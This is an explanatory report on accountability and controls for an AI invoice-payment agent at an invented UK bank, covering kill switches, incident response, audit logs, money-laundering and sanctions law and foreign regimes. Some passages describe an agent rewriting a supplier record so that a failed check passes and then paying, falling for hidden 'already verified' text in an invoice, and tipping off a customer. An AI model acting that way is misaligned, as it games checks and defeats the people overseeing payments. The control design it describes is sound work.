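Citigroup and Knight both had many warnings. At Citigroup, the covering desk did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about large orders, and the second team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The usual monitoring desk was understaffed, with one job unfilled for a year.

An alert about the invoice agent should therefore go to a specific person on duty with the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone. If nobody responds within five minutes, the agent should pause automatically. At its normal pace, it would make about 42 more payments in that time.

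Too many false alarms would make these pauses disruptive, and staff would start dismissing alerts unread. The bank can limit the disruption by pausing only part of the service, such as payments to new accounts or one customer's payments. To keep reviewers alert, S&W's consultancy guide *The Mills Review and the governance response* recommends rotating them and measuring how often they challenge the AI's work.

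Trading firms must also have someone outside the trading desk watch trading in real time. For the invented bank, this could be an employee in operational risk who does not report to the head of payments. This second person matters most when 40 customers are waiting and the first watcher is reluctant to stop the service.

### Switching it off

The off switch should cut the agent's access to the payments system, because a message telling the agent to stop relies on the software that has just gone wrong. Several people should be able to use the switch, but only a designated manager should be able to turn the agent back on. Staff should disconnect the agent before they look for the cause of the problem. At Knight, trading continued while engineers searched for the cause.

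A trading firm can cancel orders that nobody has accepted yet, and can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, though perhaps at a loss. A bank has less chance to undo a mistake, because most UK transfers arrive within seconds. Switching the agent off therefore does very little, on its own, about payments already sent.

The switch can stop more payments if the bank holds each one in a queue for 30 minutes. If someone notices a fault after 45 minutes, only the payments from the first 15 minutes will have left. That is 125 payments instead of 375, and the worst case falls from £3.75 million to £1.25 million. UK law generally gives a bank until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the recipient's bank, and few invoices are so urgent that half an hour matters. The delay would be much harder to justify for an agent that traded shares.

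Someone also has to pay the invoices while the agent is off. A clerk who spends two minutes on each can pay 240 a day, so five clerks could handle 1,200 of the 4,000. The bank needs to decide beforehand which to pay first, perhaps wages and bills due that day. If it has kept no clerks, the manager on duty may hesitate to switch off the agent because nobody would get paid. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their continuity plans every year, including their arrangements for shutdown. The bank should test its plan by turning the agent off on an ordinary working day.

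A Bank of England speech that Berchem quotes describes simulations to explore whether entire markets need kill switches that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A similar switch for payments would be much more disruptive, because shops and employers cannot put payments on hold until confidence returns.

### The first day after a wrong payment

The order of work matters because some evidence and some money disappear quickly:

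1. **Stop.** The person on duty cuts off the agent, or the affected part of it, cancels everything in the queue and asks the receiving banks to freeze what they can.
2. **Preserve the logs.** Someone outside the payments team copies them before anyone repairs, restarts or updates the agent. The bank asks the supplier to keep its own records as well.
3. **Notify the regulators.** The bank makes a first report with the facts it has and corrects it later.
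4. **Repay.** The refund deadline for unauthorised payments will probably pass before the investigation finishes, so the bank cannot wait for it.
5. **Establish who knew what.** An investigator who does not report to the head of payments compares the logs with emails and interviews, and finds out who saw each warning and what they could have done about it.

Different people can do several of these jobs at once, but nobody should try to repair the agent before somebody has copied the logs.

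More than one notification duty may apply. The FCA's Principle 11 and the PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 require a bank to tell its regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. The Payment Services Regulations also require it to report a major operational or security incident without undue delay, and to tell customers if the incident might affect their financial interests. If the incident is also a personal data breach, the bank normally has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. One misread digit would rarely justify a call to the FCA, but sixty forged invoices paid in seven minutes after a check had failed probably would. The bank should write down its thresholds and telephone numbers in advance, because a team leader on duty on a bank holiday may have to decide whom to notify.

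The investigation should examine the firm's controls as well as the fault that caused the loss. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly kept using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not ask more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders, and the much larger loss came ten months later. If the invoice agent misreads an account number printed in an unusual typeface, the bank should at least teach it to read that typeface, but should also ask why no control flagged the number as new.

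### What the log must hold

Trading firms must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. For every material change to their software, they must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Firms need a fuller record for an agent, because it chooses its own steps between reading an invoice and paying it.

| What to record | The question it helps to answer |
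|---|---|
| The original invoice, and the payee, account number and amount that the agent took from it | Did the agent misread a genuine invoice or correctly read a forgery? |
| The customer's consent and the limits in force at that moment | Was the agent allowed to make this payment? |
| The versions of the language model, prompt and tools, and the contents of the agent's memory | Was this the agent that the bank had tested? |
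| Each tool the agent used, in order, with the time, the request and the result | What did the agent do before it paid? |
| Every check, including those that failed | Was there a warning? |
| Who approved the payment, and what was on their screen | Could that person have spotted the problem? |
| Each alert, who received it and what they did | Who knew, and when? |
| Every change to a limit, the prompt or the software, with who made it and who approved it | Who created the conditions for the mistake? |

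In the earlier case, the agent changed a supplier's record to match a forged invoice, reran the account number check and then paid. A log that kept only the final result would show a successful check. An investigator needs the failed check, the old account number and the change the agent made between the two checks.

The bank has to store the agent's actual output in a log, because a language model may give a different answer if it is run again. The log should include any explanation the model gave for its actions, but investigators should give more weight to the record of what the agent did. The agent must not be able to edit or delete the log.

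The cost of storage doesn't justify leaving information out of the log. If each payment's record took up a megabyte, including a scan of the invoice, the log would grow by 4 gigabytes a day, or about a terabyte in a working year, which a bank can easily afford to store. The bank is more likely to discover after a loss that the log, despite its size, lacks the one item it needs. To find such gaps sooner, it could pick a payment at random each month and ask someone outside the team to explain, from the log alone, why the agent made it.

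## Meeting anti-money-laundering duties when an agent pays

A payment to the correct account on a genuine invoice can still get the bank into legal trouble, because the money may come from crime or the supplier may be under sanctions. Much of the law on money laundering depends on what a person knew or suspected, but software cannot suspect anything in the legal sense, even if it has processed every warning sign.

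### The officers whom the law names

The invented bank could choose which senior manager answers for its invoice agent, but it has less freedom with money laundering because the Money Laundering Regulations 2017 specify some of the posts. A business must appoint a nominated officer unless it is one person working alone. It must also make a board member or senior manager responsible for its compliance with the Regulations if its size and nature justify it. It must tell its supervisor who these people are within 14 days of appointing them. The FCA's rules add the SMF17 function, which the nominated officer normally holds.

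| Person at the invented bank | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Board-level officer | The bank's compliance with the 2017 Regulations as a whole |
| Nominated officer | Considering staff's reports of suspicion and deciding whether to tell the National Crime Agency (NCA) |
| SMF17 holder, normally the nominated officer | Overseeing the bank's systems and controls against money laundering |
| Head of payments | What the agent may pay, for whom and within which limits |

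The nominated officer must be able to overrule a colleague who wants a payment to go out. HMRC's *ECSH33111*, a page from the tax authority's handbook for supervising other kinds of business, tells inspectors to confirm that this officer is senior enough to work effectively and independently. The head of payments would not be independent, because every report may delay a payment and annoy a customer.

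The two jobs also carry different risks. The head of payments may face a regulator's penalty if the agent performs badly, while a nominated officer can go to prison. Section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* makes it a crime for this officer not to report to the NCA as soon as practicable after a colleague's report gives reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. The head of payments cannot make or veto the decision on whether to report.

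Section 331 covers information that reaches the nominated officer through a disclosure under section 330, which must be made in the course of somebody's employment. An agent has no employment, so an alert it sends straight to the officer may not count as such a disclosure. The officer could not safely ignore the alert, because section 330 has a separate offence for anyone in a regulated business who receives such information and does not report it. The bank should still have an employee read and report each alert, to avoid disputes over which section applies.

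Companies with only a payment or e-money licence have no SMF17, because they are outside the SM&CR. The 2017 Regulations still require them to have a nominated officer and someone who monitors and manages compliance with their money laundering controls. So a payment company must have someone who answers for reports of suspicious payments, even if nobody on record answers for its agent's payment limit.

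### Whose money is criminal

Sections 327 to 329 of the Proceeds of Crime Act set out the three main money laundering offences: concealing, converting or transferring criminal property; taking part in an arrangement that helps someone else keep or control it; and acquiring, using or possessing it. The maximum sentence is 14 years. Property counts as criminal only if it comes from a crime and the accused knows or suspects this.

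The 60 forged invoices in the earlier example probably do not involve the bank in any of these offences. The £90,000 belonged to honest customers until the fraudster received it. In *R v GH* in 2015, the Supreme Court held that money from fraud victims became criminal property only when it arrived in the account set up to receive it. The receiving bank therefore has the more serious laundering problem, but the bank in the example may still have to report what it learns about the fraudster.

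The position changes if the customer is the criminal. Suppose a car wash that banks with the hypothetical bank takes cash from drug dealers. One morning it deposits £9,500 in cash, then uploads a £9,400 invoice for "management consultancy" from a company registered three weeks earlier. Even if the agent reads the invoice correctly, the bank may help turn drug money into what looks like a consultant's fee by paying it.

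A bank that suspects this can ask the NCA for consent before it pays. If it gets consent, it does not commit one of the main offences by paying. The NCA has seven working days to answer, and the bank may treat silence as consent. If the NCA refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, which a court can extend by up to 186 days. According to Allen & Overy's *Courts can side step consent regime under POCA but not often*, a customer can get a court to order payment without the NCA's consent only in exceptional cases, such as when the bank has acted in bad faith.

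A bank operating a customer's account can make a payment below a set threshold without consent and without committing a main offence, even if it suspects the money is criminal. Regulation Tomorrow's *The Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) (Threshold Amount) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025) explains that this threshold rose from £1,000 to £3,000 on 31 July 2025. The invented agent's average payment is half the new threshold, so most of its payments would not need consent.

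But the exemption does not remove the duty to report. The government's *Guidance on money laundering reporting obligations* (2024), written when the threshold was still £1,000, tells firms to consider separately whether section 330 requires a report. The car wash could also split its £9,400 invoice into four of £2,350, each below the threshold. The NCA might then learn about the payments only after the bank had made them. To prevent this, a bank needs a check that adds up a customer's payments to the same supplier.

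### Who suspects when only the agent has seen the signs

The usual definition of suspicion comes from *R v Da Silva* (2006), a Court of Appeal case. Hilda Da Silva's husband managed the coffee bars at King's Cross station and claimed wages for people who were not working there. The wages went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal was enough to convict her.

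The appeal judges thought this set the bar too low, although they upheld her conviction. They said that to suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be firm or based on reasonable grounds. The judges also allowed for someone who has a suspicion, thinks again and honestly dismisses it.

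Suppose the agent's log for the car wash contains this entry: "Supplier three weeks old. Cash deposit nearly matches invoice. Possible laundering. All required fields present. Paying." If a clerk had written that note, a jury could easily find that the clerk suspected laundering. The clerk could rebut this only by showing that they had honestly dismissed the idea. But the agent wrote the note, and nobody at the bank has opened the log.

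One possible answer is that nobody suspected anything. This is probably correct for the three main offences, because software is not a person and no person formed a suspicion. But the result is uncomfortable, because a bank could reduce its staff's exposure to the most serious offences by making sure that no employee looked at an invoice.

Parliament partly closed that route with section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*. Someone working in a regulated business can commit the offence of failing to report even if they suspected nothing, as long as they had reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering. The official *Commentary on Sections* (2002) calls this a negligence test. The test suggests another answer, that the law should look to the staff who ought to have been alerted.

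This works well if the agent sent the alert to an analyst who left it unread for a week, but less well if the agent only wrote to its log. Section 330 requires that the information "came to" the accused in the course of the business. It is hard to say that one line in a log of 4,000 payments came to the head of payments, who had no reason to read it. An employee also has a defence if they did not know or suspect anything and their employer had not given them the required training. Analysts may therefore escape liability if the bank has never taught them what the agent's alerts mean.

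Prosecutors have rarely tested this. Kingsley Napley's *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase* (2021) reported that they had seldom used the offence, which carries up to five years in prison. In 2021 the Crown Prosecution Service decided that it could charge someone with the offence even without enough evidence that laundering had taken place or been planned. It may also soon have more cases to choose from. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) promised 500 more officers in September, and said annual convictions for money laundering had risen to almost 4,000.

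The remaining answer is that the firm itself suspected. A bank is a legal person, it owns the log, and it chose to have software read it, so this answer matches most people's sense of who is at fault. However, English criminal law generally attributes to a company the state of mind of particular people who run it, and no court appears to have held that a bank suspects whatever its software has flagged. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known. That approach suited a program that followed fixed rules, but it would be of little help with a language model, because no programmer wrote a rule about car washes.

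Under current law, the bank's staff are probably not guilty of the main offences if only the agent saw the warning, and their liability for failing to report depends on where the warning went. The fairest rule would treat the firm as having suspected, since the firm decides where warnings go. Parliament would probably have to enact it, because a criminal court is unlikely to read "suspects" that broadly.

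But someone who turns off alerts because they fear what the alerts will show already thinks laundering is a real possibility, which is all that *Da Silva* requires.

A bank also needs a genuine suspicion to justify delaying a customer's payment, because refusing to pay normally breaks its contract with the customer. In *Shah v HSBC*, a customer claimed more than $300 million after the bank held up his transfers while it sought consent. HSBC won in 2012, after the officer who had reported the transfers gave evidence about what he had suspected. If an agent held and reported a payment automatically, the bank would have no officer to give that evidence.

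### One invoice, from upload to report

To avoid both problems, the bank needs to get the warning to a person before the money leaves. The car wash's invoice might go through these steps:

1. **Checks.** The agent extracts the supplier's name, account number and amount. A separate screening system compares the name with the UK sanctions list, and the payment with the customer's usual behaviour. It notices the cash deposit, the new supplier and an amount just below the £10,000 approval limit.
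2. **Alert and hold.** The screening system blocks the payment and sends the case to an analyst. The agent cannot release it.
3. **A human decision.** The analyst looks at the invoice, the account history and the public record of the supplier. If the analyst thinks laundering is a real possibility, they report it to the nominated officer that day. If not, they write down why and release the payment.
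4. **A second human decision.** The nominated officer checks what else the bank knows. Perhaps two other customers have paid the same consultancy. The officer decides whether to report to the NCA and, because £9,400 is above the threshold, asks for consent to pay.
5. **The answer.** The bank pays if the NCA consents or the seven working days pass in silence. If the NCA refuses, the payment waits.

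The third step should not become a formality. If screening stops 0.5% of the day's payments, analysts have 20 cases, which take five hours at 15 minutes each. If it stops 5%, they have 200 cases and need 50 hours, more than six people can work in a day. A bank with one analyst would then be tempted to let the agent close the easy cases, which would again make it unclear who had formed the suspicion.

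Reporting everything automatically would not solve this either. IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance*, a note from a professional body for insolvency practitioners, gives national totals of 866,616 suspicious activity reports and 57,666 requests for consent in that year. If 40 banks each ran an agent like this one and each agent reported 20 payments a day, they would add 200,000 reports over 250 working days. The IPA tells its members that the quality of reports matters more than the quantity.

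The agent creates a new risk while a payment is on hold, because it may tell the customer why. Suppose the car wash's owner asks why the consultant has not been paid, and the agent replies that the payment is undergoing a money laundering check. Telling a customer about a report of suspected money laundering can be a crime, known as tipping off, if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. The agent cannot commit that crime, and it may be hard to find a person who did, but the owner has still been warned. The safest remedy is to keep the reason for a hold out of every system the agent can read, so that it can tell the customer only that the payment is pending.

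The rules on delaying a payment depend on whom the bank suspects. Since October 2024, UK payment rules have let a bank hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if it has reasonable grounds to think that someone has deceived its customer into paying, for example with a forged invoice. If the customer is the suspected launderer, this extension does not apply and the bank has to rely on the consent procedure.

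### An agent that pays and also screens

A bank could save money by having the invoice agent also do the screening, since it has already read the invoice. This would remove an unplanned but often useful check. When clerks paid invoices, a person outside the screening system saw every one and could point out suspicious purchases, such as a car wash that seemed to be buying a lot of consultancy.

Suppose the agent misses one suspicious invoice in ten, and a separate screening system also misses one in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only one in 100. If a single language model does both jobs and fails on the same invoices, the bank still misses one in ten. A fraudster who gets that model to accept hidden text saying that the supplier is "already verified" defeats both checks.

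Using a second agent for screening helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first agent. A copy of the same model with a new prompt may well repeat them. The bank would get more protection from simple rules that the agent cannot change, such as holding any payment above £3,000 to a supplier less than three months old.

*The Mills Review and financial crime* (2026), by the consultancy Baringa, describes how the Review applies its autonomy spectrum to financial crime work. At the lowest level, AI summarises a customer's file. At higher levels it sorts alerts, then investigates suspicious activity and drafts the report, and finally changes the bank's detection methods while people watch for drift. Baringa advises firms to decide for each control what AI may do alone, what it may only recommend and what must stay with people. At the invented bank, the decision to report must stay with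 people, because a person is criminally liable if nobody reports.

Baringa also observes that criminals don't need approval from a model risk committee, and concludes that the bigger danger is banks responding too slowly. It is right that a bank that takes six months to approve a new check will always be behind. This is a reason to use more AI to find suspicious payments, which a bank can do without having the paying agent judge its own work.

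Baringa warns that detection can fail silently, with "clean dashboards over missed risk". If alerts fall from 20 a day to five, the cause is more likely to be a faulty update than more honest customers. The bank can test the system by planting invented suspicious invoices and counting how many it catches. The nominated officer should have a say in any change to the screening, and the head of payments should not be able to make one alone.

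### Sanctions, where nobody needs to suspect anything

Under UK sanctions law, a bank generally must not pay listed people and companies whose assets are frozen. Since June 2022, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the Treasury, has been able to impose a civil penalty without showing that anyone knew or suspected that the payment was forbidden. The maximum is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater, and in 2025 OFSI consulted on doubling both. A single £1,500 invoice payment to a sanctioned supplier could therefore, in theory, cost the bank £1 million.

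In practice, OFSI considers how serious the breach was and what the firm did to prevent it. In 2022, a company owned by a newly sanctioned person withdrew £250 in cash from its account with Wise, a payments company. Wise's screening had flagged a possible match, but its procedures left the debit card working. OFSI published details of the breach in 2023 and did not fine Wise.

The case suggests how screening can fail when an agent pays. The invented bank might screen an invoice when it arrives, and the government might then add the supplier to the list while the payment waits in a queue. The bank should therefore screen again just before releasing the money. The agent might also drop a supplier's middle name or correct an unusual spelling, and the changed name might no longer match the list. The screening system should check both the name exactly as printed and the agent's version.

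OFSI may also penalise an officer of a company if the company's breach happened with the officer's consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. Criminal prosecution still generally requires knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect. The table shows how liability varies by rule.

| Rule | What a person must have known or suspected | If only the agent saw the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Main laundering offences | That the property came from crime | Probably no offence |
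| Failure to report | Nothing, if they had reasonable grounds to suspect | It depends on whether the information reached anybody |
| Money Laundering Regulations | Nothing | The bank may be liable for weak controls |
| Civil sanctions penalty | Nothing | The bank may be liable for the payment itself |

### What weak controls have cost banks

The largest recent penalties on Britain's new app-based banks concerned controls that had not kept up with growth. The FCA fined Starling £29 million in 2024. Starling had grown from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. In January 2023 it discovered that, since 2017, its automated screening had checked customers against only a fraction of the full sanctions list. It had also promised the FCA that it would not open accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but then opened more than 54,000 such accounts.

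In July 2025 the FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million. Monzo had accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street. Like Starling, it also broke a restriction on accepting high-risk customers, signing up more than 34,000 of them between 2020 and 2022.

Neither case concerned an AI agent, and the FCA did not have to prove that anyone had suspected a particular customer. Starling's screening failure is the more useful warning. A system that checks names against only part of the list reports few matches, which looks like good news, and apparently nobody questioned this for more than five years. The invented bank could catch such a fault in an afternoon by running 100 test invoices with names from different parts of the list.

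The FCA does not appear to have penalised any individual over either bank's failures. An investigator would still want to know who had allowed the business to grow faster than its controls. Before the invoice agent goes from 1,000 payments a day to 4,000, the head of payments should have to show the nominated officer that screening and the analysts can handle the extra volume, and the nominated officer should be able to delay the increase.

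### Compliance officers who paid personally

Regulators have pursued compliance officers more readily. In 2016 the FCA fined Steven Smith, the former money laundering reporting officer of Sonali Bank UK, £17,900 and banned him from similar roles. The bank paid £3.25 million and could not accept deposits from new customers for 168 days. Internal auditors had warned about the bank's controls, but Smith had reassured the board that the controls were working. He had also not done enough to get the staff his department needed.

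In 2014, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, sought $1 million from Thomas Haider, MoneyGram's former chief compliance officer. It said he had not cut off shops in the company's money transfer network despite strong evidence that some were helping fraudsters. One department had received customers' fraud complaints, but the staff who filed suspicious activity reports did not get that information. A federal court ruled in 2016 that the law allowed a penalty against an individual. Haider settled the next year for $250,000 and agreed not to do compliance work at a money transmitter for three years.

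Smith's case is the closer warning for the invented bank's nominated officer, who will have to tell the board whether the agent's screening works. The supplier's word would be a poor basis for that assurance. If 200 alerts arrive each day and the team can review only 50, the officer should give the board both figures and ask for more analysts or fewer payments.

The lesson from Haider's case is that the nominated officer needs information held by other teams. At the invented bank, the team that handles refund claims will know which accounts have received payments on forged invoices. If the nominated officer is never told, the agent may keep paying those accounts for other customers.

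This record is somewhat unfair, because the officers who were supposed to raise the alarm were personally penalised, while the managers who profited from growth often were not. A nominated officer who cannot pause the agent could end up in the same position. The bank can reduce that risk by letting the officer stop the agent from making suspicious types of payment, and by recording each time the business overrules the officer's advice.

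### Whether the bank itself has committed a crime

Until December 2023, prosecutors could usually convict a large company of a crime like money laundering only if someone at the very top was guilty. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, the company is now also guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime, which includes the main money laundering offences, while acting within the scope of their authority.

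"Senior manager" has a wider meaning here than in the SM&CR. It covers anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it, whether or not a regulator has approved them. The head of payments would almost certainly qualify, but a product manager who adjusts the agent's prompt probably would not.

An agent's payment cannot trigger this rule unless a person has first committed the offence. But if an analyst emails the head of payments about the car wash, and the head of payments lets the agent carry on despite thinking the analyst may well be right, the head of payments may have committed a laundering offence, and so may the bank. The agent would have no greater part in the offence than the payments system.

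The same Act created the offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies to large organisations, those meeting at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. A bank with £8 billion of assets would almost certainly qualify. The bank commits the offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee, commits fraud intending to benefit the bank or its clients. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

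The Act counts a company's "agent" as an associated person, but only in the older legal sense of the word. Software is not a person and cannot be dishonest, so an invoice agent that invents a false statement has not committed fraud. But suppose an employee in the refunds team knows that customers' payments were unauthorised and has the agent tell them their losses were push payment fraud, because this halves what the bank has to pay. The employee could be guilty of fraud, and the bank could be guilty of failing to prevent it. The bank's fraud procedures should therefore cover who can change what the agent tells customers.

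Under the Fraud Act 2006, a false statement can count even if a system receives it without human involvement. A criminal who sends forged invoices to the agent therefore cannot escape liability by saying that no person read them. Parliament has not passed a similar provision for warnings that a machine receives.

The offence of failing to prevent fraud does not cover money laundering. The most realistic criminal charge against a bank over laundering is a breach of the money laundering regulations, which can be proved without showing that anyone suspected laundering. In 2021 NatWest became the first bank convicted of such a breach, under the 2007 regulations, and a court fined it £264.8 million. A gold dealer in Bradford had deposited about £365 million over five years, including £264 million in cash. NatWest's automated monitoring had misclassified some of the cash as cheques, which it treated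 as less risky.

Some NatWest employees reported their suspicions, and one noticed that the banknotes smelled musty. The bank did not act properly on the reports, but an agent reading the gold dealer's invoices would not have noticed the smell. The prosecution did not charge any individual at the bank.

Under the 2017 Regulations, a bank has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence. Its officers can also be guilty if they consented to the breach or it resulted from their neglect. This is close to the test the head of payments would face from the FCA, but the penalties here can include prison.

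### International changes in 2025 and 2026

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, revised its rule on payment information in June 2025. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply the revised rule, which standardises the details that must accompany cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000. FATF also expects firms to use checks that can reveal a payment to the wrong recipient. An invoice agent that pays foreign suppliers will have to collect the required details accurately, which is harder when an invoice omits some. Regulation Tomorrow's *Money laundering* reports that in October 2026, at the first meeting under a UK presidency, FATF's members agreed on further action against threats including fraud, scam compounds and virtual assets.

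The EU is going further, with a single regulation that will apply directly in all 27 member states from 10 July 2027. International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026) explains that national rules had differed because each member turned EU directives into its own law. The new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt will directly supervise some of the riskiest firms from 2028. In October 2026, it consulted on a central database for supervisors. The rules will affect the invented bank if it has a subsidiary in the EU.

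Unlike the UK's Regulations, the new EU regulation explicitly covers AI. It lets firms rely on automated decisions but requires "meaningful human intervention" for some, including whether to accept or drop a customer and whether to carry out a one-off transaction for someone who is not a regular customer. Paying an ordinary invoice from an existing account involves neither decision, so this provision would not clearly require a person to look at the car wash's £9,400 payment.

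The EU regulation may still deal with the unread warning better than UK law does. It requires a report when the firm itself knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that funds come from crime. A supervisor could therefore argue that the agent's log gave the bank reasonable grounds for suspicion, without having to show that an employee had read it.

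## Assigning responsibility for the same agent in other countries

Suppose the invented bank starts serving businesses in Sydney, Dublin, Singapore, Hong Kong, New York and Frankfurt, and uses the same invoice agent with the same limits in all of them. Different people answer for the agent depending on the city. In Sydney the bank has to register an executive with the regulators. In New York it does not have to name anyone in advance, although one bank executive once paid an American regulator $17.5 million, more than 150 times what TSB's former chief information officer paid.

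No international body can make countries assign responsibility in the same way. The Financial Stability Board warned in June that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026), but the Board's recommendations aren't binding. The table simplifies each country's position as of December 2026.

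| Place | Who answers | What they must do | Personal consequences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior manager for the area | Take reasonable steps to avoid the firm's breach | Unlimited fine, suspension or ban | Law |
| Australia | Registered "accountable person" | Take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm's standing and material breaches of listed laws | Disqualification and loss of bonus; a fine only for involvement in the firm's breach | Law |
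| Ireland | Holder of an approved role who is responsible for the area | Take any steps reasonable in the circumstances to avoid the firm's breach | Fine of up to €1 million, or disqualification | Law |
| Singapore | Senior manager whom the firm identifies | Manage their function properly and remain fit and proper | Ban, under a separate law | Guidelines |
| Hong Kong, banks | "Manager" whom the bank reports to its supervisor | Comply with banking law | Prosecution for some breaches | Law |
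| Hong Kong, brokers and fund managers | Manager in charge of a core function | Meet the regulator's conduct standards | Fine of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit, or a ban | Circular backed by law |
| US, banks | Nobody named in advance | Avoid breaches of law and unsafe practices | Fine, removal or ban | Law |
| US, brokers | Registered supervisor | Supervise reasonably | Fine, suspension or ban | Industry rules and law |
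| EU | The board as a whole | Approve, oversee and answer for the management of technology risk | Varies by member state | Law |

### Australia and Ireland

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) is one of the regimes most similar to the SM&CR. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025, as MinterEllison's *Financial Accountability Regime* explains. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises firms' soundness, runs it jointly with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which supervises their conduct. Directors and the most senior executives have to register as accountable persons. The head of payments would be one only if payments were a significant part of the Australian business. Otherwise, a more senior executive would answer for the agent.

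Section 22 of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Financial Accountability Regime Act 2023* (2023) sets out what reasonable steps include. MinterEllison lists suitable governance and controls, procedures for finding and fixing problems, a response to non-compliance, and "safeguards against inappropriate delegation". Arguing over whether anyone can "delegate" to software would hardly help the executive, because a payment limit that the agent cannot change is a sensible safeguard under any of these headings.

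The Australian test is easier to pass than the British one in one respect. An Australian executive must try to prevent damage to the bank's prudential standing or reputation, and material breaches of certain laws. A single £90,000 loss to forged invoices might involve neither. In Britain, the same loss could expose a weakness in controls that breaks the FCA's rules, and the manager would then have to answer for it.

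Parliament also chose not to fine executives who merely fail to take reasonable steps. The regulators can disqualify such an executive, and the bank must cut their bonus. Australian banks generally have to defer at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for at least four years. An executive with a A$200,000 bonus therefore has A$80,000 at risk from that year, and deferred bonuses from several other years may also be at risk.

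APRA and ASIC are simplifying the regime. On 16 June 2026 they announced that they would raise the threshold for notifying changes in accountability and stop asking for details of accountable persons' direct reports, aiming to finish by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC and APRA announce FAR changes to reduce administrative burden* (2026). They will also drop the list of "key functions" that a firm must assign to named people, as Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime* reports. The list includes technology and scam management, which both bear on the invoice agent. A bank will still have to decide who covers these functions, but it will no longer have a form that shows when it has forgotten one. The regulators expect firms to build the regime into their own accountability arrangements and keep refining them,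 according to ASIC and APRA's August draft guide, *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026).

APRA and ASIC have addressed their recent warnings about AI mainly to boards. ASIC told firms to give their board and risk committees its letter on frontier models, which gives an investigator a dated record of who had read it. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC’s coordinated approach to frontier AI* links this to a 2026 Federal Court decision, *ASIC v Bekier*, which applied directors' ordinary duty of care to the oversight of technology and operational risks. Another law firm's article, Thomsons' *From awareness to action*, concludes that AI belongs in the FAR's accountability framework. Neither regulator appears to have created a separate accountable role for AI agents.

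Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) resembles the SM&CR even more closely. *S.I. No. 147/2024* (Central Bank of Ireland, 2024), which set it up, requires banks, many insurers and some investment firms to allocate responsibilities to people in senior roles and to submit statements and a map of those responsibilities. The Central Bank approves these people before they are appointed. The listed roles include chief operating officer and head of a "material business line", so the head of a small payments team would probably not hold a listed role, and responsibility would pass to someone who did.

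Ireland's regime covers branches of banks from outside the European Economic Area, including, since Brexit, British banks. The Irish duty of responsibility works much like the UK's, and the Central Bank has to prove its case. But Ireland caps an individual's fine at €1 million, and the High Court normally has to confirm the fine.

Irish law also covers payment companies better than UK law does. SEAR does not apply to them, but it is only one part of the Individual Accountability Framework, which McCann FitzGerald's *The Individual Accountability Framework and Senior Executive Accountability Regime* (2026) describes as strengthening accountability across regulated firms. The framework's conduct standards do apply to people in important roles at payment companies. If the invented bank moved its agent into a payments subsidiary in Dublin, the person running that subsidiary would still have a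 personal duty to take reasonable steps to control the business, whereas in London that person could escape the equivalent duty.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Regulatory & Supervisory Outlook*, published in February 2026, includes a "spotlight" on supervising AI. A summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, *ECB advances IReF to simplify bank reporting*, singles out agents as a particular concern because they can operate with very little human supervision. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Further Amendments Made to Central Bank of Ireland’s Pre-Approval Controlled Functions List*, the Central Bank plans to review both its list of approved roles and SEAR in 2027. The review would be a natural time to say which role should answer for an agent.

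### Singapore writes guidelines for agents

Since September 2021, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has expected firms to identify their senior managers and what each one does. Its guidelines on individual accountability cover chief executives, heads of business, technology and risk, and others. Ignoring the guidelines is not in itself illegal, but MAS can consider this when judging how risky a firm is.

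MAS consulted on separate AI guidelines in November 2025. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* lists four parts: oversight, risk management systems, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the firm's skills and capacity. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the board and senior management should oversee AI risks "with clear accountabilities" and set the firm's appetite for risk. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions, including payment companies.

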